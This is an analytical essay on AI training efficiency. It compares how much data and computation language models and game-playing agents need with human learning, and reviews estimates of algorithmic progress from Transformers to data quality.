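In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts the limit at roughly 10, which is close enough. He counts 100 trillion synapses in the brain and about 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. If a synapse is equivalent to a parameter, the brain is 20 times as large and would need about a quarter as much data. Knoche's figure of a 15-fold size advantage gives almost the same reduction. Size alone is therefore a poor explanation for a gap of five orders of magnitude.

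The saving is larger for models that are small for the amount of data they use. Developers often train such models on purpose, because a small model costs less to run. Kim and colleagues mention current models with 2,000 tokens per parameter, when about 20 would be compute-optimal. If a network is k times smaller than the best size for its data, the saving from infinite size becomes:

(1 + (β/α) × kᵅ)^(1/β)

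By this formula, an infinitely large network could match one that is 10 times too small with about 27 times less data, and one that is 100 times too small with about 150 times less. Llama 3.1-405B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, was only about two times too small, and the formula gives an 11-fold saving. The 8-billion-parameter model in the same family was trained on just as much text, and an infinitely large network could match it with about 90 billion tokens, or roughly 170 times less.

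Knoche's argument from size is therefore stronger for cars than for language. For Llama 3.1-405B, an 11-fold cut in data still leaves a nearly 7,000-fold gap in word count. If the network in a Tesla were 1,000 times too small for its data, and driving followed the same constants as web text, a big enough network would need about 1,000 times less data. That could cover much of the gap that remains when a teenager's whole life counts as practice, but nobody has shown that driving follows those constants.

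The formula also assumes that the model reads each text once, but people training an enormous network on very little data would repeat the texts. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, points out that the formula treats a second reading as new text and can't represent a network that memorizes its data. In experiments with repeated text, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that larger networks gained more from additional data than smaller ones did, whereas the formula implies the same gain at every size. Extrapolating the formula to infinite size and little data is therefore unreliable, and experiments are a better guide.

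### Reading the same text many times

The simplest way to need less data is to train on the same text more than once. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as training on that much new text, but that further passes helped less and less. By their formula, four passes are equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 times as much text, and no number of passes is equivalent to one pass over more than about 16 times as much.

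Kim and colleagues found that a model gets worse if it trains on the same text too many times. They gave their models 200 million tokens, about as many words as a person takes in by age 20. After enough repetition, a network starts to memorize passages, and its predictions on unseen text get worse. Muennighoff's formula can't show this, partly because he and his colleagues left out most of the runs where it happened.

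The remedy was much stronger weight decay, an old technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step of training. Patterns that recur throughout the text keep pushing the parameters back up, while one-off details fade. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. Using a different measure, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that strong weight decay cut the penalty for repetition by about 70%.

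With weight decay tuned, larger networks did better again. The best ordinary model had reached a loss of 3.75, and the new results followed a simple curve, with N in billions of parameters:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The largest network, with 1.4 billion parameters, did as well as the ordinary recipe would with 2.09 times as much text. A curve fitted to four network sizes predicts that an infinitely large network would reach only 2.29 times. This is more direct evidence than Patel's calculation against brain size as the explanation for human data efficiency, because the networks learned from roughly as much text as a person encounters. On 200 million tokens, a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would gain almost nothing over one 100,000 times smaller. But this prediction extrapolates far beyond the four sizes, and it applies only to text.

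Kim and colleagues found that training several networks worked better than enlarging one. They started each network from different random settings and averaged the predictions. One explanation they cite is that several clues often point to the same answer, and a single network tends to rely on one of them, while a group can use more. Five networks of 1.4 billion parameters matched what the ordinary recipe achieves with 3.75 times as much text. They estimate that infinitely many infinitely large networks would reach a loss of 3.17, matching the ordinary recipe with 5.17 times as much text. A loss of 3.75 is equivalent to guessing among 43 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.17 to guessing among 24.

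The extra computation is large. If each of the five networks was trained on 16 passes through the text, as in the recipe for ensembles, training took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total. The same computation could train one billion-parameter model on about 21 billion tokens of fresh text, a hundred times as much as the five networks had. Anyone with that much text would do better to train the single model.

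The finished model doesn't have to need much compute to run, though. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight networks, each with 300 million parameters, and trained a single network of that size on a mixture of the generated text and the original data. That network kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Text generated by just one network also improved a new network of the same size.

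Their most striking result is a 17.5-fold saving in data on mathematics. Eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each given further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three tests. One copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens got 39.2%. But that copy used settings from an earlier study, which updated the parameters after batches of text that were too large. On the 4-billion-token set, smaller batches alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%. Better settings might also have raised the full-dataset score substantially, which would make the saving smaller.

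Xu and colleagues give another example of a weak baseline. Language models that learn to fill in randomly hidden words had seemed more data-efficient than the usual kind, which predicts the next word. With ordinary weight decay, the hidden-word model had a lower loss than the next-word model, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the hidden-word model reached 3.48 and the next-word model 3.42. Xu and colleagues then trained next-word models on hidden-word versions of the text as well as the original. They estimate that this is equivalent to having 1.3 times as much data, but it roughly doubles the computation in each step. They report that the score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing would get 50%.

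These savings would matter little for frontier models if they shrank as the data grew. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the savings to persist, since the curves for all their recipes fall at nearly the same rate. Qin and colleagues found that repetition helps less as the corpus grows, and in their fit the benefit depends almost entirely on corpus size. Rereading 200 million tokens without limit helps at most as much as adding about 22 times that amount of fresh text. For 12 billion tokens, the limit is about 4 times. For 15 trillion it would be about 0.2 times, although that is 500 times more text than they tested. Both forecasts go far beyond the data, so we can't tell from them which is right for a frontier model.

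### A contest with 100 million tokens

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens of web text, half the amount in Kim's main experiments. It has categories with different limits on computing time. *q0* (2026) describes how to convert an entry's loss into a data saving, by estimating how much text an ordinary training run needs to reach the same loss. Ordinary runs reached a loss of 3.37 on 400 million tokens and 3.05 on a billion, for example, so an entry that reaches 3.05 on 100 million tokens has a data saving of 10 times.

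The table below applies that method to the best results in each category up to early May 2026. The last column relies on Q Labs' statement that its standard machine, with eight H100 chips, does about 100 times as much computation in an hour as an ordinary single pass over the text requires.

| Category | Loss | Data saving | GPU-hours | Computation, in single passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.332 | 4.4 times | 2 | 25 |
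| 1 hour | 3.195 | 6.1 times | 8 | 100 |
| 2 hours | 3.144 | 7.5 times | 16 | 200 |
| Unlimited | 3.001 | 12 times | 2,176 | 27,000 |

The unlimited entry used more than 270 times as much computation as the one-hour entry and got only twice the data saving. In March, Q Labs announced a tenfold saving with ten networks of 1.8 billion parameters each. That run took about 700 GPU-hours, equivalent to nearly 9,000 single passes. Ordinary training on a billion tokens would take the computation of perhaps ten passes, or somewhat more with a larger network. The Q Labs run therefore used hundreds of times as much computation as ordinary training would need for the same result.

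Some progress came without extra computation. The first one-hour entry, in February, took 47 minutes and reached a validation score of 3.402. By late April, a 15-minute entry had beaten it with less than a third of the computation. Most of the improvements were small changes to the network's design and training schedule, such as shuffling whole documents and averaging the parameters from different points in training. They improved both data and compute efficiency, but the saving in data rose only from 3.9 to 4.4 times. Some of the smallest gains may be luck, because entrants compete on a single validation score.

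The BabyLM challenge sets a similar limit of 100 million words but tests models on grammar and language understanding. The winning design in the first round, in 2023, outscored models that had trained on trillions of words. People's advantage in data efficiency may therefore be small for grammar, which learners can pick up from a modest amount of text. Many entrants presented easy material before hard material, but most of them gained little. In the 2024 round, no entry in the track that combined images with text beat the organizers' baselines. The organizers also found a strong relationship between the computation an entry used and its average score. The 2025 rules limited entrants to ten passes over the data.

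### Making new training text

Developers can also use computation to rewrite existing text as new training data. Qin and colleagues tested this by having a small model rephrase each document as a question, a table or another format. Training on the paraphrases helped the smallest networks more than repeating the original text did, but at 20 tokens per parameter, repetition was better for networks above about 190 million parameters.

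Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining goes further than rephrasing. Developers first search the corpus for pairs of related documents. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the example of a research paper and the code that implements it. The developers then train a model to write one member of a pair after seeing the other, run it on documents throughout the corpus, and add the results to the training text. The pairs directly teach the model that two documents express the same idea, which ordinary training doesn't do because it treats documents as unrelated.

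*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model and up to a trillion tokens. Compared with rereading the same corpus, the method improved question answering by up to about 60% as much as 20 times as much unique text would have. The first few doublings of data usually help most, so this gain is probably equivalent to having less than 12 times as much unique text. The final models read equal amounts of text, but the method needed extra computation to find the pairs, train the model that writes the new text, and generate that text.

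In 2026 Lee and colleagues reduced the data needed by using training material that contains no language. They used cellular automata, which are grids where a fixed rule updates each cell based on its neighbors. They generated many grids, each with a different random rule, and trained a network to predict what came next. They discarded grids that were too regular or too chaotic, judging this roughly by how well each grid's file compressed. To predict the remaining grids, the network had to infer each rule from what it had already seen.

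After about 160 million tokens of this, the network trained on ordinary text, mathematics or code, and reached a given performance 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a network that started from random settings. It also did better than a network first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of web text, ten times as much. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input. The network had apparently learned a general skill for finding and applying rules. This is a small, artificial version of a useful prior, and it saved both data and computation.

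### Practice inside a world model

In reinforcement learning, the scarce data are often the learner's own attempts, and practice inside a world model can replace many of them. The original EfficientZero (Ye et al., 2021) came close to the Atari scores of DQN, an earlier DeepMind program, with 1/500 as much play.

Its successor, EfficientZero V2 (2024), compresses each game screen into a list of numbers and learns a model that predicts how each action changes the list. Before each move, it tries several actions in this model and spends more of its search on the promising ones. It also goes back over old moves with its improved model to work out what it should have done.

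Wang and colleagues tested it on 26 Atari games with 400,000 frames of each, about two hours of play. They set a random player's score at 0 and a human tester's at 1. EfficientZero V2 had an average of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and beat the human on 15 games. A few huge wins raise the average. These are some of its best and worst results:

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
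| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The human beat every deep learning program in the comparison on nine games: Alien, Amidar, BattleZone, Freeway, Frostbite, Hero, Ms. Pac-Man, Private Eye and Seaquest. In most of these, the player has to explore a maze or take many correct steps before getting a reward. A world model can't help much with a part of the game that the learner has never reached. People can use the kind of cues that Dubey's games masked to guess where to go. EfficientZero V2 starts without the knowledge needed to interpret those cues, so its wins in the fast, simple games are impressive, and its losses don't show that its learning rule is at fault.

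Dreamer 4 (2025), by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, applies the idea to Minecraft, a building game in which a player must make a series of tools before mining diamonds. Its world model learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, and the agent then practiced only inside that model until it was tested in the real game. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way, and it did better overall than earlier agents that used 100 times as much data. But it found diamonds in fewer than 1% of its attempts, and 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work, far longer than most people need to learn the game.

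Screen recordings are much easier to collect than records of which keys the player pressed. In one test, Hafner and colleagues gave the model key presses for only 100 of the 2,500 hours. It still learned to predict the effects of actions nearly as well as when it had key presses for every hour. A learner could therefore get most of its knowledge of a world by watching, and need only a little practice to connect that knowledge with its own actions.

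Byrnes counts practice inside a world model as experience, just as he counts AlphaStar's self-play. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, which played about 40 million games against itself. He would still consider 40 million an important number even if only 100 of those games had needed a real simulator and the rest could have happened "in its head." He reasons the same way about reading a text several times. He agrees that such techniques help a developer who has plenty of chips and little data, but considers them somewhat off-topic when comparing people with machines.

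His objection would be weaker if people did a lot of imagined practice without noticing. When rats rest, their brains replay recent routes, perhaps 20 times faster than the rats ran them. If people replayed experience at that speed for all six years they sleep before age 18, they would gain 120 years of practice, compared with AlphaStar's 13,300 years of StarCraft alone. A commenter on Knoche's essay suggested that people might run very fast unconscious simulations, but Byrnes said he didn't find that plausible. If he is right, world models of the current kind might give AI human data efficiency without learning as people do. The difference might matter to a developer only because imagined practice takes computation.

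### What the savings cost

| Method | Data saved | Computation | Improves both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 17 times larger, by the formula | 4 times | 4.3 times as much | No |
| Kim and colleagues' five networks | 3.75 times | Enough for one pass over 100 times as much fresh text | No |
| Slowrun, unlimited category | 12 times | 27,000 single passes | No |
| Slowrun, 15-minute record against the first entry | 1.1 times | Less than a third as much | Yes |
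| Training on hidden-word versions as well | 1.3 times | About double per step | No |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | Up to 60% of the gain from 20 times the text | Equal final training, plus the cost of writing the text | Not shown |
| Cellular automata | 1.4 to 1.6 times | Less, after a short extra stage | Yes |
| Original EfficientZero against DQN | About 500 times | Many imagined moves for each real one | Not shown |
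| Dreamer 4 against earlier agents | 100 times | A large video model plus imagined practice | Not shown |

The table mostly supports Knoche's view that learning from less data requires more computation. The methods that clearly improved both data and compute efficiency reduced the data needed by less than a factor of two. Reductions of 100 times or more came only in games, where the world is small enough for a program to learn a good model of it. Nobody has shown a world model that saves as much data across the range of things a language model deals with.

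We can't multiply the savings together to see how much of the language gap they would close, because several rows share techniques. The Slowrun entries, for example, already include repeated reading, strong weight decay and networks far too large for their data. If their measured 12-fold saving held at Llama's scale, it would reduce the 75,000-fold gap between Llama 3.1 and an adult to about 6,000-fold.

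People may still need less data because their brains use more computation. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain uses about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per word, while Kim's five networks used about 7 × 10¹¹ per token. The unlimited Slowrun entry used about 3 × 10¹³ if its chips ran at 40% of full speed, which is still a hundred times less than the brain. A developer could match the brain's computation, but the last 270-fold increase only doubled the saving in data. Unless the returns improve, another hundredfold increase with the same methods would leave nearly all of the gap. Something else would have to explain the rest, such as the prior, experience outside language or an algorithm that makes better use of the computation.

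## Where past gains in training efficiency came from

The best available evidence on premise 4, that a small group could find and use a much better learning algorithm, is how earlier improvements came about. If researchers made training more efficient through hundreds of small refinements, five people would have little hope of matching them, but if a few large steps produced most of the gains, another such step is easier to imagine. It also matters whether researchers could see the gains from those large steps in cheap experiments, because a small group can't afford expensive ones.

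### Measuring progress by the computation saved

Researchers measure progress in compute efficiency by comparing the least compute used to reach the same performance in different years. If this was 10²¹ FLOP in 2020 and 10²⁰ in 2022, training became ten times more efficient in two years. Most people call this algorithmic progress, although better training text can produce it too.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard older estimate. It fitted a scaling law that allows for methods improving over time to more than 200 language model results on two standard collections of text, dating from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, or roughly 22,000-fold over the whole period. Growth in computation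 still improved the models more than better methods did.

The estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result greatly in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. The formula also assumes that an improvement saves the same share of computation in small and large training runs, which turned out to matter a great deal.

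### Two large steps and many small ones

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They started with ablations on a modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they put one feature back to its older form and measured how much more computation the network then needed.

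| Modern feature | Older form | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer | Rescaling them after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU units | GeLU units | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Older schedules | Under 1.05 times |

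Multiplying such savings together exaggerates the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed four features back to their older versions at once, the network needed 1.33 times as much computation, whereas multiplying the separate results gives 3.55 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than a Model T because the parts don't fit together.

They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and must store everything it has read in a running summary of fixed size, while a Transformer can use each earlier token directly. At this small scale, all the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Published estimates for three changes they didn't test give further factors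 of 2 for mixture-of-experts networks (which use only some of their parameters on each token), 3 for better text and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying all of these gives a total of about 76-fold, and the estimate by Ho and colleagues is 290 times larger.

Most of the missing gain appears when the runs get bigger. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

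LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

Modern Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

To reach the same loss as a Transformer, an LSTM needs computation that grows as the Transformer's computation to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, where C is the training computation in FLOP, so ten times as much computation makes the advantage about 2.4 times as large. Epoch AI reports that the advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

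Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training run and about 1,500 times less compute than GPT-4's training used. At that size they estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold, the product of 352 from switching from LSTMs to an early Transformer, 3.7 from a better balance of parameters and data, and 2.6 from everything else. The first two factors depend on scale and account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, perhaps because of better text or many small, uncounted improvements.

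The balance of parameters and data was a mistake that took two years to correct. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law that told developers to put most of any extra computation into a larger network. With ten times the budget, a developer following it would make the network about 5.4 times larger and the training text only 1.9 times longer. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow by roughly similar factors, about 2.8 and 3.5 with its original constants. Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for how much computation the older advice wastes, which produces these figures:

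| Size of the training run | Time on one RTX 4090 | Computation used, relative to the better balance |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 35 hours | 1.01 times |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2 weeks | 1.2 times |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 5 years | 3.7 times |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4) | 8,000 years | About 60 times |

The times assume the gaming card's basic speed of 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Someone with one card would have had almost no chance of noticing the mistake, because it made almost no difference in runs small enough for that card. Anyone planning a run as large as GPT-4's had a lot to gain from finding it.

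The advantage of the Transformer, the largest step on record, also grows with scale, but it was already about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which the same card performs in 13 seconds. Anyone who had the idea and tuned the network properly could have seen on very little hardware that it worked. A good design can easily look bad with the wrong settings. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, found it nearly impossible to train larger Transformers with plain gradient descent on batches of more than 128 examples.

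The estimate of 352 for that step is very uncertain, because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the estimate extends the curve by about five orders of magnitude. If the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP is held fixed, the total gain would be 485-fold if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and nearly 36,000-fold if it were 25% larger. Researchers have also spent years finding the best settings for large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so tuning the LSTMs better might narrow the gap. But the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the measured gain whichever exponent is right.

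### How one switch can look like steady progress

A scale-dependent improvement can produce years of apparent progress after everyone has stopped improving the method. Suppose a laboratory switches in 2018 to a new method that needs a quarter as much computation as the old one at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that this advantage doubles each time the run gets ten times larger. If the laboratory makes its runs ten times larger every two years and changes nothing else, its advantage over the old method will double every two years.

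| Year | Size of the run (FLOP) | What the old method would need (FLOP) | Apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 4 times |
| 2020 | 10¹⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 8 times |
| 2022 | 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 16 times |
| 2024 | 10²¹ | 3.2 × 10²² | 32 times |

Efficiency improved eightfold in six years, or 41% a year, if the old method is the baseline, but not at all if the baseline is the 2018 version of the new method. A group whose runs stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have had the same fourfold advantage in 2018 and 2024.

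Gundlach and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. If mixture-of-experts Transformers are twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at every scale, the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not improve when measured against ordinary Transformers.

This may not explain the estimate by Ho and colleagues. A commenter on one of Byrnes's posts pointed out that the data behind the estimate include many models of different sizes from after 2018. If later models had done no better than earlier ones of the same size, the statistical method should in principle have shown no progress. The commenter conceded that computation and release date are so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy.

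Forethought uses an earlier version of the calculation by Gundlach and colleagues to compare the historical efficiency gain with the gain for a developer whose compute budget never grew. With growing budgets, efficiency improved 21,400-fold up to 2025. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it improved 155-fold, and almost all of that came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers. At least in pretraining, a developer with a fixed, modest budget has therefore gained little from other advances.

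Some of this pattern may reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers who faced a long-term limit on computation might produce methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. The leading laboratories expected their budgets to keep growing, so they had good reason to prefer methods that improve with scale. We can't tell from the record how many good small-scale methods they passed over.

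### A 600-fold cheaper GPT-2

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts most of this analysis and goes further. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and the corrected balance of parameters and data, have raised training efficiency less than 10-fold in total, or about 30% a year. He allows up to a factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts networks, less than 1.5 for the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues considered, and 2 for newer tricks they left out.

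He checks this against nanochat, a small training program by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. It matches the overall score of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy puts the cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000, for a week on 32 of Google's AI chips. Nanochat costs $73, for three hours on eight H100s. That is a 600-fold reduction in seven years, and Byrnes suggests it might break down like this:

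| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 |
| Software that makes better use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better training text | 8 |

Byrnes didn't run any experiments to separate these four factors, and many other sets of four numbers would also multiply to 600. He says he checked nothing in detail and has no experience training language models. The hardware factor is the firmest, since it comes from a published trend in prices. Without it, algorithms, software and text together account for a 100-fold saving in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

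Byrnes's software factor may be too high. According to figures listed by a commenter, one large training run in 2019 reached 30% of its chips' maximum speed, and Llama 3.1 reached about 40% in 2024. Another commenter noted that GPT-2 was trained on Google chips, which are easier to use at close to full speed than GPUs. If software saved less than Byrnes thinks, better text or algorithms must have saved more.

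Byrnes's total for algorithms has also drawn criticism. A commenter counted more than a dozen published techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and estimated that one of them, the Muon optimizer, gives about a twofold saving. Gundlach replied that they had tried to explain gains only up to early 2023, and that he considers several of the later techniques important. Byrnes then raised his estimate, which had been between 3 and 5, to 10.

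Published techniques may also be an incomplete sample. In 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to save computation, often by a factor of 1.2, sometimes by 2 and occasionally by about 10. He guessed that the total was around fourfold a year. Byrnes finds this hard to believe, since fourfold a year for seven years would be more than 16,000-fold. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, if a company buys more chips and the chips then spend more of their time waiting for data, engineers may work to restore the old level of use. Their work might count both as more computation and as a better algorithm. Another commenter answered that Amodei was describing only the current rate. Nobody outside the companies can check whether they have found tenfold improvements and kept them secret.

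### Better text

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training text explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. His main example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. He says Qwen3 is vastly more capable, though their designs are practically identical. Llama 2 trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also trained on huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and exam-style questions, which Millidge likens to preparing a child for an exam from birth.

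Qwen3 was also trained on far more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quality. Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new designs on old and new text with the same amount of computation. Patel and Han (2026) ran a very similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with different combinations of recipe and text using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

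At the largest size, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year from both changes, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would give. Gundlach and colleagues found something similar when they reversed several changes at once.

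The result supports Millidge for small models, but probably exaggerates how much the text matters at the frontier. A small network has little capacity, so it benefits from having the junk removed, while a large one can learn the junk and still learn what is useful. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text many times. According to a paper Forethought mentions, it is best not to filter at all if there is enough computation.

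The experiment may also understate what new designs contributed. Patel and Han point out that much of the work on these designs went into making large runs possible, for example by keeping the runs from breaking down partway through. Such an improvement saves nothing in a run small enough to work without it.

A small group can easily reproduce only some of the gains from training text. Nanochat learned from a public collection, so anyone can repeat that part of its saving, but the solutions that companies pay experts to write are expensive and mostly private. Byrnes says that this would not matter for the kind of AI he expects, because its abilities would not depend on training text. If he is right, we also can't use the gains from text to estimate how large an advance such an AI would be.

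### Catching up with existing models

Much higher estimates come from measuring how quickly the training computation needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Aaron Scher used this approach in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a December 2025 post from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he found the successive models that had reached the score with less training computation than any earlier one, and drew a line through them.

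The lines fell by about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. An average weighted toward the scores Scher considered most informative was 57-fold. Taking other evidence into account, he expects about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

One critic argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were responsible for the result, because almost any later model would look efficient compared with models that used so much computation. Scher removed both and recalculated. The average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. Grok 3 does badly distort one of the lines, because a model with a similar score and much lower estimated training computation appeared about a week later. But the critic came to agree that catching up is much faster than threefold a year, and forecast nearly 13-fold for the following year.

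Scher also compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with roughly a tenth of the training computation. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers and costs more to run. Scher counts only training computation, so part of the apparent gain is a shift of computation from training to inference. Developers have also had more chances to train newer models for the benchmarks.

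Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, makes catching up even easier. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training computation. That 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model, which has to exist first. Distillation can therefore help many developers reach last year's frontier with little computation, without helping any of them pass the current one.

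*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found a similar difference between the frontier and the models behind it. The study used the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to separate the effects of computation, release date and developer. Among the large developers, the computation needed for a modest score fell 50-fold between early 2023 and early 2025. At the frontier, computation explained 80% to 90% of performance. The best model in the study's last period used nearly 5,000 times as much computation as the best model in its first period, while methods that spread across the whole field improved efficiency 7.5-fold.

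They also found that efficiency differed widely between developers. Microsoft, known for small models trained on artificial text, used its computation about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did. A company could therefore be far ahead in efficiency without leading in capability. The data end in March 2025, too early to include most reasoning models, so computation used in pretraining may matter somewhat less now.

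Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI in early 2026. Their error ranges spanned 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess, including the stages after pretraining, was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He finds this figure suspicious because it implies that methods became about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs aren't all that different. He thinks better training text and scale-dependent improvements explain much of the gain but isn't sure that the numbers add up.

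| Estimate | What it measures | Gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm since 2018, without the Transformer | 1.3 times |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and text, small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstructed pretraining gains, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | Gains shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | About 3.4 times |
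| Epoch AI | All training, current rate | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| Scher's post | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

These figures measure different things, which explains much of the disagreement. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a single range for how much less computation is needed each year to reach a given capability, from 3 times less to 60 times less. The low end is a pretraining estimate, and the high end includes distillation, reasoning and better training text. The high estimates are more relevant to how soon a small group could copy today's models, while the lower ones are better evidence of how fast learning algorithms themselves have improved.

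### How large the next step would have to be

A single idea, such as the Transformer, can save a great deal of computation, so a sudden jump in efficiency is conceivable. Forethought reports that, by extrapolation, the Transformer was about 91 times as efficient as an LSTM at the training sizes of 2017. A group that alone had the Transformer could have matched a rival's LSTM with about 1% of the computation.

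Byrnes's version of the argument requires a much larger gain. His figure of 2 × 10²² FLOP for training a brain-like system is 25,000 times less than Grok 4's training took. That reduction is about 70 times the estimated gain from the Transformer at 2023 sizes, and slightly more than the gain Ho and colleagues found from all improvements between 2012 and 2023. With Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed, a childhood takes about 900 times less computation than Grok 4's training. This is within a factor of three of the Transformer's gain, so a step of that size has a near precedent, but the resulting run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP would occupy ten H100s at full speed for almost two years.

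A small group would also need the benefit of a new method to be clear in small runs, and for several important methods it isn't. Besides the balance of parameters and data, Forethought gives the example of mixture-of-experts networks, whose advantage grew with scale in two studies, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. It also thinks reinforcement learning on mathematics and code probably depends on scale, because small models such as GPT-2 succeed too rarely to learn much from it.

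Small experiments can mislead in the opposite direction too. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A group without much hardware would have trouble telling these apart from the few that keep working.

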